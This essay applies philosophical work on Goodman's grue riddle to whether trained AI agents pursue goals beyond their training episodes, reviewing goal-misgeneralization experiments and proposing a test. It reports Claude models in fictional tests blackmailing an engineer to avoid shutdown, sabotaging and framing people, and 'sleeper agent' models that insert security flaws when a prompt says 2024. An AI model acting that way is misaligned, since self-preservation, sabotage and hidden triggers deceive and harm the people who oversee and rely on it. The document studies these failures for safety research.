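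### If nobody had examined the emerald

Frank Jackson proposed an influential version of this answer in 1975. Schramm's *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue* (2014) quotes Jackson's condition and illustrates it with diamonds. Suppose every diamond we have seen glinted in the light, but somebody had polished them all. We shouldn't expect unpolished diamonds to glint, because we know the ones we saw wouldn't have glinted without polishing.

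Suppose that all the things in our sample have a property *G* and a feature *H*. We can't extend *G* to things without *H* if we know that the sampled things would not have had *G* without *H*. For the emeralds, *H* is "examined before *t*". Without *H*, a green emerald would still have been green but would not have been grue, so we can extend "green" to the unexamined emeralds, but not "grue".

Someone who grew up with "grue" could object that the unexamined stone would have been grue, and therefore blue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, distinguishes two versions of this objection. The first claims that an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone looks at it. Physics and chemistry give us good reasons to reject that claim, independent of the argument about grue. In the second version, the objector agrees with us about all the physical facts but disagrees about which imagined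 situations are most similar to the real one. Warren answers this version by setting *t* at the start of 2020. After that date, the objector infers that a newly found emerald is blue, then looks at it and sees that it is green. The objector's judgments of similarity are consistent, but anyone who uses them to predict an emerald's colour will keep getting it wrong.

Schramm agrees with Jackson about what would have happened to the emerald, but thinks Jackson hasn't explained why this matters. Schramm's explanation is that what would have happened is part of the evidence. If we accept as evidence that an emerald is green, we accept that it is green whether or not anyone examines it. If we accepted in the same sense that it is grue, we would have to accept that it would have been blue if nobody had examined it. We can't consistently accept both, so the same stones can't confirm both hypotheses.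 At most one of them has support, but this argument doesn't establish which.

In *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, Freitag considers how our beliefs depend on each other. Suppose we draw 99 of the 100 balls in an urn and find that they are all plastic, but we know that the last ball is wooden. All 99 balls are "plastic or blue". If we could extend this description to the last ball, we could conclude that it is blue, since we know it isn't plastic. The same reasoning would work for any other property in place of blue.

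Freitag argues that we believe the balls are "plastic or blue" only because we believe they are plastic, and we know that being plastic doesn't extend to the last ball. Similarly, we believe the emeralds in our sample are grue only because we believe they are green and that we have sampled them, and being sampled never extends to the unsampled emeralds. If we forgot which emeralds were in our sample, we would still believe they were green but would no longer have a reason to believe they were grue. Dorst raised the symmetry objection against this account too. In *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue*, Freitag replied that Dorst had confused the way beliefs depend on each other with beliefs about what depends on what.

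### Tamara's sensor

Freitag could not think of a plausible case in which someone's belief that the stones are green depends on knowing that they are sampled, while the belief that they are grue does not. Thorn and Schurz (2024) describe one in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*. Tamara has a sensor that detects whether things are grue, but she can't see their colours and doesn't know the date. The sensor shows that all the emeralds in her sample are grue. She then learns that the time is *t*, infers that she examined them all before *t*, and concludes that they are green.

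Tamara's belief that the emeralds are green depends on her belief about when she examined them, but her belief that they are grue does not. Under Freitag's rule, she should therefore expect the other emeralds to be grue, which means blue. Thorn and Schurz think she should expect them to be green, like anyone else who knows that the sample is green. They add that Warren's later account, which combines conditions like Jackson's and Freitag's, gives the same wrong answer.

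A condition like Jackson's isn't enough on its own either. Suppose we describe each person in a sample so precisely that nobody else fits any of the descriptions. We then join the descriptions with "or" and add "or left-handed" to the end, making one long predicate. Everyone in the sample would have satisfied this predicate even if we hadn't sampled them, so it meets the condition. But if we extended it to everyone else, we would have to conclude that they are all left-handed.

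Thorn and Schurz instead identify two conditions under which ordinary induction is reliable. The sample must be random, and choosing a different sample must not change the objects themselves. They simulated random samples of 100 objects from a population of 10,000. For an ordinary property, the proportion in the sample differed from the proportion in the population by less than 4 percentage points on average, even in the worst case. For a grue-like property, which belongs to sampled objects that have the ordinary property and to unsampled objects that lack it, the difference could be as large as 99 points.

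Neth also starts from random sampling, but defines independence by probabilities instead of by what would have happened. Suppose we will examine two emeralds in a random order, and there is a 40% chance that both are green and a 60% chance that both are blue. Here a stone is grue if it is green and we examine it first, or blue and we examine it second. If we learn that a particular stone is green, we are still equally likely to examine it first or second. If we learn instead that it is grue, there is a 60% chance that we will examine it second. Being green is therefore independent of the order of examination, but being grue is not.

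### Moving the end of the episode

None of these philosophers was discussing learned goals, so this paragraph extends their tests. Suppose an agent gets a point for each coin it collects. One episode ends at step 100, and the agent could collect another coin at step 120. If the developers had let the episode run until step 150, that coin would also have earned a point. The link between coins and reward doesn't depend on step 100, which favours extending the goal "get coins" past that step.

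But Jackson's condition is about things already in the sample, such as a coin that the agent collected at step 80. If the episode had ended at step 60, the coin would still have been a coin, but it would not have earned a point in that episode. "Coin" therefore passes the test, as "green" does, while "earns a point in this episode" fails it, as "glints" does for the polished diamonds. The test supports extending the pursuit of coins beyond the episode, because coins remain coins there even if nobody rewards them.

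For a system that wants reward itself, the result depends on exactly what it wants. Suppose that the system is acting at step 80, and consider the coin at step 120 again:

| Is this true of the coin at step 120? | Episode ends at step 100 | Episode ends at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a coin | Yes | Yes |
| It earns reward, if another episode starts immediately | Yes | Yes |
| It earns reward, if training stops when the episode ends | No | Yes |
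| It earns reward in the same episode as step 80 | No | Yes |

The last row describes the bounded goal. Whether the coin counts toward that goal depends by definition on where the episode ends, just as whether an emerald is grue depends on when someone examines it. Reward in any episode passes the test only while someone is still giving rewards. So the test supports an unbounded goal more clearly for coins than for reward.

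The bounded goal may still be a good generalization. Jackson's condition restricts when we can extend a property from things with some feature to things without it. An agent with the bounded goal extends a pattern from earlier episodes to new ones, but it doesn't extend its pursuit of reward past the end of an episode. The pattern passes Jackson's test because the agent cares just as much about a reward when the choice and the reward both move to a later episode.

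Developers also have an advantage over the gemologist if training takes place in a simulation, because they can restart an episode from a saved state and let it run longer. The gemologist can't go back and leave an examined emerald unexamined to see what colour it would have been.

### Episodes of 50 to 200 steps

Developers can also vary the length of episodes during training. Suppose they choose each length at random, with every whole number from 50 to 200 equally likely, and the agent can collect one coin per step. An agent that wants only "coins in the first 100 steps" stops collecting at step 100. This costs it coins in 100 of the 151 possible lengths. Its average loss per episode is:

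$$\frac{1}{151}\sum_{L=101}^{200}(L-100) = \frac{5050}{151} \approx 33 \text{ coins}$$

The average episode has 125 steps, so the agent misses about 27% of the available coins, and training will push it to keep collecting. If every episode had lasted 100 steps, it would have missed none. Episodes longer than 100 steps are like emeralds that someone digs up after *t* and finds to be green.

An agent that wants "coins until this episode ends" loses no coins at any episode length. If episodes are independent, an agent that wants coins forever loses none either. But an agent that wants "coins in the first 200 steps" also loses none, because no episode lasts longer than that. An agent that stops at step 190 loses only about 0.36 coins per episode, so the pressure against this goal is weak. Varying the length has ruled out the fixed limit of 100 steps, but a limit of 200 is now as untested as the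 limit of 100 was before.

If all episodes have the same length, the training data can't show whether the step number or the end of the episode matters. Varying the length makes it possible to distinguish them. If the environment also gives a warning before the end, the agent has a reason to learn to recognize it, although the warning can help with planning under either goal.

Random episode lengths can also make the two goals favor different choices. Suppose that at step 50 the agent can give up one coin now to get two at step 150, without knowing when the episode will end. Only 51 of the 151 possible lengths reach step 150, so accepting gives up 1 coin for an average of 0.68 within the episode, and training will discourage it. If the game resets at the end of each episode, an agent that wants coins forever also has no reason to accept, because the two coins often never arrive. But if the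 game world continues and the coins arrive anyway, this agent gains by accepting, so training discourages a choice that serves its goal. If every episode had lasted 200 steps, agents with either goal would have accepted.

Without such a trade-off, varying the episode length can't teach the agent whether to care about coins after the episode. If the developers make an episode longer to include the coin at step 120, that coin is then inside the episode. Being inside the incentivized episode is therefore like being sampled in Freitag's account, since every consequence that an update has responded to is inside and every consequence that updates could not respond to is outside. Training also fails Thorn and Schurz's requirement of random sampling, because consequences after the episode ends have no chance of entering the sample, however the developers choose the episode lengths.

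### Does gradient descent consider what would have happened?

A REINFORCE update contains no term for the reward the agent would have received if the episode had ended later. Over many episodes, though, the updates compare actions, so their averages estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Varying the episode length allows a similar comparison for the boundary. The agent collects coins at steps 60, 120 and 180, and each coin earns the same reward if the episode is still running. Training includes real episodes of both lengths, so no part of the process has to represent a longer version of a short episode. This resembles Neth's test more than Jackson's because it relies on frequencies in the data.

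Without this variation, an agent may learn something that fails Jackson's test. For example, one agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. If the coin had been somewhere else, running to the right would not have earned the reward. A person who knew this would not have extended "run to the right" to levels with the coin in a different place, but the agent did because it had never trained on such a level. So even if "get coins" passes Jackson's test and "get coins in this episode" fails it, we can't infer that training will produce "get coins".

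A more capable model might work out for itself that the coin at step 120 would have earned a point in a longer episode. But this is a belief about how the developers give rewards, and a model with either goal could hold it. The belief gives a model whose goal is reward only in the current episode no reason to collect the coin.

Freitag's account may be a better guide to networks than to people, because it makes the answer depend on what the learner detects directly. Thorn and Schurz consider this a flaw, since the right prediction about emeralds shouldn't depend on whose senses we use. But we should expect what a network learns to depend on its inputs. An agent that sees coins on a screen but never sees its score is likely to represent coins before it represents episodes. An agent whose screen also shows a score that returns to zero at the start of each episode receives something close to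 e-reward, much as Tamara's sensor lets her detect grue directly. If networks tend to extend what their inputs show most directly, the first agent should be more likely to pursue coins past the end of the episode, and the second should be more likely to pursue its score within the episode. Developers could test this guess by training two agents that differ only in whether the score appears on the screen.

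## What do trained networks do when their data leave the goal open?

People who expect training to produce an unbounded goal often assume that a network drops any restriction its data don't enforce. The most directly relevant experiments use games about places and colours, and their results partly support this assumption. Fewer experiments deal with time, and most of those measure something other than the horizon of a learned goal.

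### Coins, walls and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies. The result was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training.

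Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward throughout training, and the agents reliably learned to go right. But neither goal is a restricted version of the other, so this result doesn't show whether networks drop restrictions.

A follow-up test comes closer. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. No agent had ever been past it, so "go right" and "go right as far as the wall" fitted the training record equally well. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running. It had learned "go right", with no stopping point. Training episodes had always ended at the wall, so the agent had never needed to learn to stop.

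The learning algorithm also trains a *critic*, which guides the policy's training by estimating how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, not when it had gone beyond it. So training had made the critic sensitive to a boundary that the policy ignored.

In another game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Here, too, the agent had learned "collect keys" without the restriction "while there are chests left to open".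 Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal because the agent came across them more often than it got rewards.

These two results are the best support for the claim that networks prefer unrestricted generalizations, but both concern behavior within an episode. An agent that runs past a wall has extended a habit of movement, and we can't tell from this whether it would give up one coin now for two in the next game.

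Small changes to the data had very different effects in different games. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agents learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there. The researchers then trained new groups of agents with the cheese placed randomly in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent loses little reward by following a slightly wrong rule, so training does little to correct it. Similarly, a few trade-offs between episodes might be enough to remove an unbounded goal if the agent loses a lot of reward in each one, but not if it loses almost none.

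### Yellow, or bright in the green channel?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it had learned its target's colour rather than its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason. They used a simpler maze, which cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent could find the yellow line using either grid alone.

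Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The first group seemed to choose by shape and the second by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the difference came mostly from which channel each agent had learned to use. They then replaced the background textures with plain black and offered new agents a red line and a green line. Among the agents with a preference, about half preferred the red line and half the green. Which line an agent preferred accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

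An agent that looks for "bright in the green channel" has dropped part of the description "bright in red and green, and dark in blue". This fits the idea that networks leave out conditions they don't need, though the random seed, rather than the data, determined which condition the agent kept. What counts as a condition also depends on the inputs. Yellow seems like a single quality to us, but these agents received it as a combination of channel values. Reward in the current episode could be a single quality to an agent whose screen shows its score.

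Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare results by training 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. One of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and still moved through the maze competently. Forecasts may therefore have to estimate what proportion of training runs will produce a given horizon, and testing one agent could be misleading. The researchers caution that their maze may have been too simple for the agents to learn any general concept of colour or shape.

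### Which training methods reach past the boundary?

The test by Krueger and colleagues is about time but uses a much simpler agent, which plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. The agent's policy has only one adjustable number, which sets the probability that it defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so each step counts as a separate episode, and an agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

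| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, counting only the present reward | Passed |
| The same, with population-based training added | Often failed, especially with large populations and frequent replacement |
| The same, with a second REINFORCE process that added up reward over several steps | Showed cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one step |
| Q-learning, counting only the present reward | Failed in three of the five runs shown |

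Carlsmith's reprint of the Q-learning results has two failures instead of three, but in both versions the outcome varied from run to run.

The table shows two ways for influence to cross the boundary. The second REINFORCE process rewards cooperation because it adds up reward over a longer period. Q-learning has no such period, but it can credit cooperation with reward carried over from the previous step. Krueger and colleagues think population-based training does both, because it sometimes produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step.

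Their second test was a prediction problem. A learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the first number fully predictable in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent didn't learn this trick, but population-based training often did.

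Moving learners between copies of the environment didn't always remove the problem, even in these simple tests. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

These results don't establish whether networks prefer unrestricted goals. An agent with one parameter has no concept of later reward to extend or restrict, so the test shows only which behavior each method reinforces. The test still matters for experiments on larger networks, because researchers who want a training record that fits both horizons have to check that their algorithm isn't rewarding one of them. They may not be able to check this on a weak system. In the simulation of content recommendation, population-based training changed the users more than ordinary training did only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, and it changed them less at low accuracy.

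### Can a network learn a rule that depends on the date?

In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers trained language models that they called "sleeper agents". Some of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Later safety training largely failed to remove this difference.

So a network can have and keep a policy that depends on the date. But the models learned this policy using examples from both years. This is like teaching someone the word "grue" with emeralds from both sides of *t*, including blue ones. A person could easily learn the word that way and still never expect emeralds to be grue after seeing only green ones. The sleeper agents therefore don't show that training would produce a dated cut-off without such examples. They do weaken one argument against that possibility, namely that networks can't easily connect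 their behavior to a calendar.

Linguists have a similar dispute about "impossible languages", which have structures that no human language has. Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models, like infants, find real languages easier to learn. In reply, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the models learn many impossible languages just as easily and lack the biases that help children. The hardest impossible language consisted of randomly shuffled words, which would give any learner trouble. If the paper is right, a pattern that seems unnatural to people may be no harder for a network to learn. But the training text in these experiments contains the strange pattern, just as the sleeper agents' training contained both years. The experiments therefore test how easily a network learns a pattern that its data show, not which pattern it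 picks when its data fit two.

*Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) defends a more orderly picture, based on quantifiers, words like "all", "some" and "most". Largely the same quantifier meanings are easy to learn for LSTMs and transformers, two very different types of network. The paper proposes that all sufficiently general learners share one ordering by ease of learning, and that measures of simplicity based on a particular language only approximate it. If so, the claim that the unbounded goal is simpler would have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of basic words.

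However, under the proposal, learners can still differ by something like the additive constant in description length, which could again reverse the order of the bounded and unbounded goals. According to the paper, different learners will also disagree about wholly unnatural meanings. A search of recent preprints found no test of a language model on grue itself.

### How far ahead do language models look?

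*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how a small language model, Qwen3-4B, represents time, and compares its choices with those of 29 other models.

They estimated how steeply models discount the future, using a standard questionnaire for people. In the usual formula, a reward of *r* after *t* days has a present value of:

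$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kt}$$

People have a *k* of about 0.013, so $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 to them now. The models' rates were three to eight times lower. At a quarter of the human rate, the same $100 would be worth about $75. The formula may not suit models, however, and their patience was unstable. Reasoning in writing first made the 4-billion-parameter version less patient and an 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

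The researchers also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the $20,000 option could meet. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared, so its mistakes aren't evidence that it prefers goals without a deadline. Only leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

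The network's internal activity is more relevant. Prompts with different deadlines produced patterns of activity that lay along a curve, from seconds to centuries. The patterns for prompts without a deadline started away from this curve but had joined it by the time the model was about to answer. So when the prompt gave no deadline, the model seemed to supply a time scale of its own rather than represent the goal as having no end point. This counts somewhat against Carlsmith's view that goals have no time limit by default, although the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of financial choice.

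Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also change the model's choices by adding a fixed pattern to its activity. At the best setting, this made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) extends the work on representation to seven models from three families. It reports that the models represent time horizons on a roughly logarithmic scale, so one day to ten days is about as big a step as one year to ten years. Shifting a model's activity along a single direction was enough to adjust the horizon.

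Dai expected training to keep turning down whatever parameters make a model farsighted, and these results suggest that language models have something like a control for farsightedness. But the experiments changed prompts and internal activity, not rewards, so they can't show whether training would shorten a model's time horizon to the end of the episode.

The logarithmic scale also raises a problem for the idea of a goal without an end point. It takes about nine and a half tenfold steps to get from a second to a century, but no finite number of steps reaches "forever". If a model's goals use this scale, its horizon might be very long but still finite. Almost any test would give the same result for a horizon of ten thousand years as for an unbounded one.

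*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned computer tasks from shorter or longer examples. Agents with longer training horizons recovered better from mistakes but also kept working on tasks they had already solved. On one task, an agent trained at the 8K setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while one trained at 16K succeeded in three of eight and took 23. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

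This persistence spread to tasks that didn't need it, much as the game agent kept collecting useless keys. Eight attempts are a very small sample, but the 16K agent's successful runs also took longer across the whole set of tasks. Persistence also differs from concern for later episodes, because an agent can work too long on its current task without caring what happens afterward.

### When good behavior stays in the chat window

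Safety training raises the same question about breadth. Developers can train a model on only some of the situations it will meet, and they hope it learns to behave well in all of them.

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, almost all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The models behaved well in chats, but in fictional tests where they could take actions, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The goals "behave well" and "behave well in chats" both fitted this training, and the models acted more in line with the second.

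Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the training didn't cover some situations, and that in those situations the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They don't think the models had learned a restricted rule. In support of their view, a model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also made the models safer in the tests, even though none of the stories were aimed at those tests.

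The researchers then tried to close the gap in several ways. The figures below are average rates of misbehavior in three tests, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations very like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
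| A larger set of these, with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as a set of near-copies 28 times its size, although in the advice the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk. It also did better than the near-copies in a wider audit. Most of the difference came from the quality of the answers. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

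Training on near-copies of the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from the tests it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats and made the instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but its test results improved faster with these changes.

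The same kind of network generalized broadly from one set of examples and narrowly from another, which is hard to explain if networks simply prefer unrestricted generalizations. Kutasov and colleagues think examples of reasoning teach principles that apply elsewhere, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Most of their experiments used one company's smaller models.

If they are right about the gap, a language model may not extend its training goal at all to consequences that arrive after the episode, because reward training doesn't cover them. It may instead fall back on how people and characters in its original training text treat the future. This would fit the entrenchment answer better than the simplicity one, because the network would be filling the gap with what it had learned before.

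Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic about how broadly such training generalizes. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results with advice, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the more obvious methods generalized poorly. It suggests that developers have to work for broad generalization, at least when a model, unlike the agents that ran through the wall, already has habits that compete with the behavior they want.

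### A direct test

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that trains agents on data that fit a bounded and an unbounded goal equally well, then tests which goal they pursue. The experiment proposed below would need only a small game.

In each 100-step episode, an agent collects coins in a field. It can spend one coin to plant a seed, which yields three coins when it ripens. White seeds take 5 steps to ripen and black ones take 20. In training, white seeds appear no later than step 95 and black ones no later than step 80, so every plant ripens before the episode ends. The walls of the field and the agent's memory carry over to the next episode, which gives the agent a reason to expect that a plant would too. Everything else resets, so nothing the agent does affects its rewards in later episodes.

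Two more features make the choice fair. A countdown shows how many steps remain, and the agent gets a bonus for standing at a gate on the last step, so it has a reason to learn when episodes end. A frost warning sometimes shows when all growing plants will die, so the agent must learn to refuse seeds that won't yield a reward instead of planting every seed it sees.

After training, the researchers freeze the parameters and offer black seeds late in the episode for the first time.

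| Offer | Harvest | Value to the bounded goal | Value to the unbounded goal | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White seed at step 90 | Step 95 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Black seed at step 78 | Step 98 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Black seed at step 82 | Step 2 of the next episode | −1 | 2 | No |
| Black seed at step 82, with frost in 10 steps | None | −1 | −1 | No |

The most useful comparison is between black seeds at steps 78 and 82. They have the same cost, delay and payment, and differ only in whether the payment comes before or after the episode ends. If agents plant the first and refuse the second, their concern for coins stops at the end of the episode. If they plant both, but still refuse when a frost is coming, their concern extends past the end. Because white seeds also appear late in training, an agent that refuses the black seed isn't just reacting to the sight of a seed near the end. The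 researchers should also offer seeds that take several episodes to ripen, because an agent might have learned to always look 100 steps ahead, and would then plant at step 82 without having an unbounded goal.

Before training, the researchers can write two simple planning programs, one for each goal, and run them on the training levels. If the programs ever choose differently, the data don't leave the goal open. The researchers also need to check that the learning algorithm counts only the current episode's reward, does not compare populations of learners, and has a critic that adds no predicted reward from after step 100.

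The test also needs agents with known horizons. One group could train with late black seeds in 2% of episodes, the proportion that made such a difference in CoinRun, and lose a coin for planting them. Another could train with updates that also count the next episode's reward. If these two groups don't behave differently, the game is too hard or the signals are too weak, and we could conclude little from the main group's choices.

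Each group should contain many agents that differ only in their random seed. If 90 of 100 agents plant at step 82, the true proportion is probably between about 83% and 94%. Detecting rare outcomes takes more runs. A horizon that appears in one run out of 500 on average has an 18% chance of appearing at least once among 100 agents, and a 63% chance among 500.

A version for language models could replace the field with a shared project folder, and the seeds with notes that take effort now and help in a later conversation. A language model already has a sense of time before this training, so the researchers could measure its internal representation of the horizon before and after, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did for deadlines in prompts. They would probably need these measurements, because the model's written reasoning may not explain its choice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is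 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
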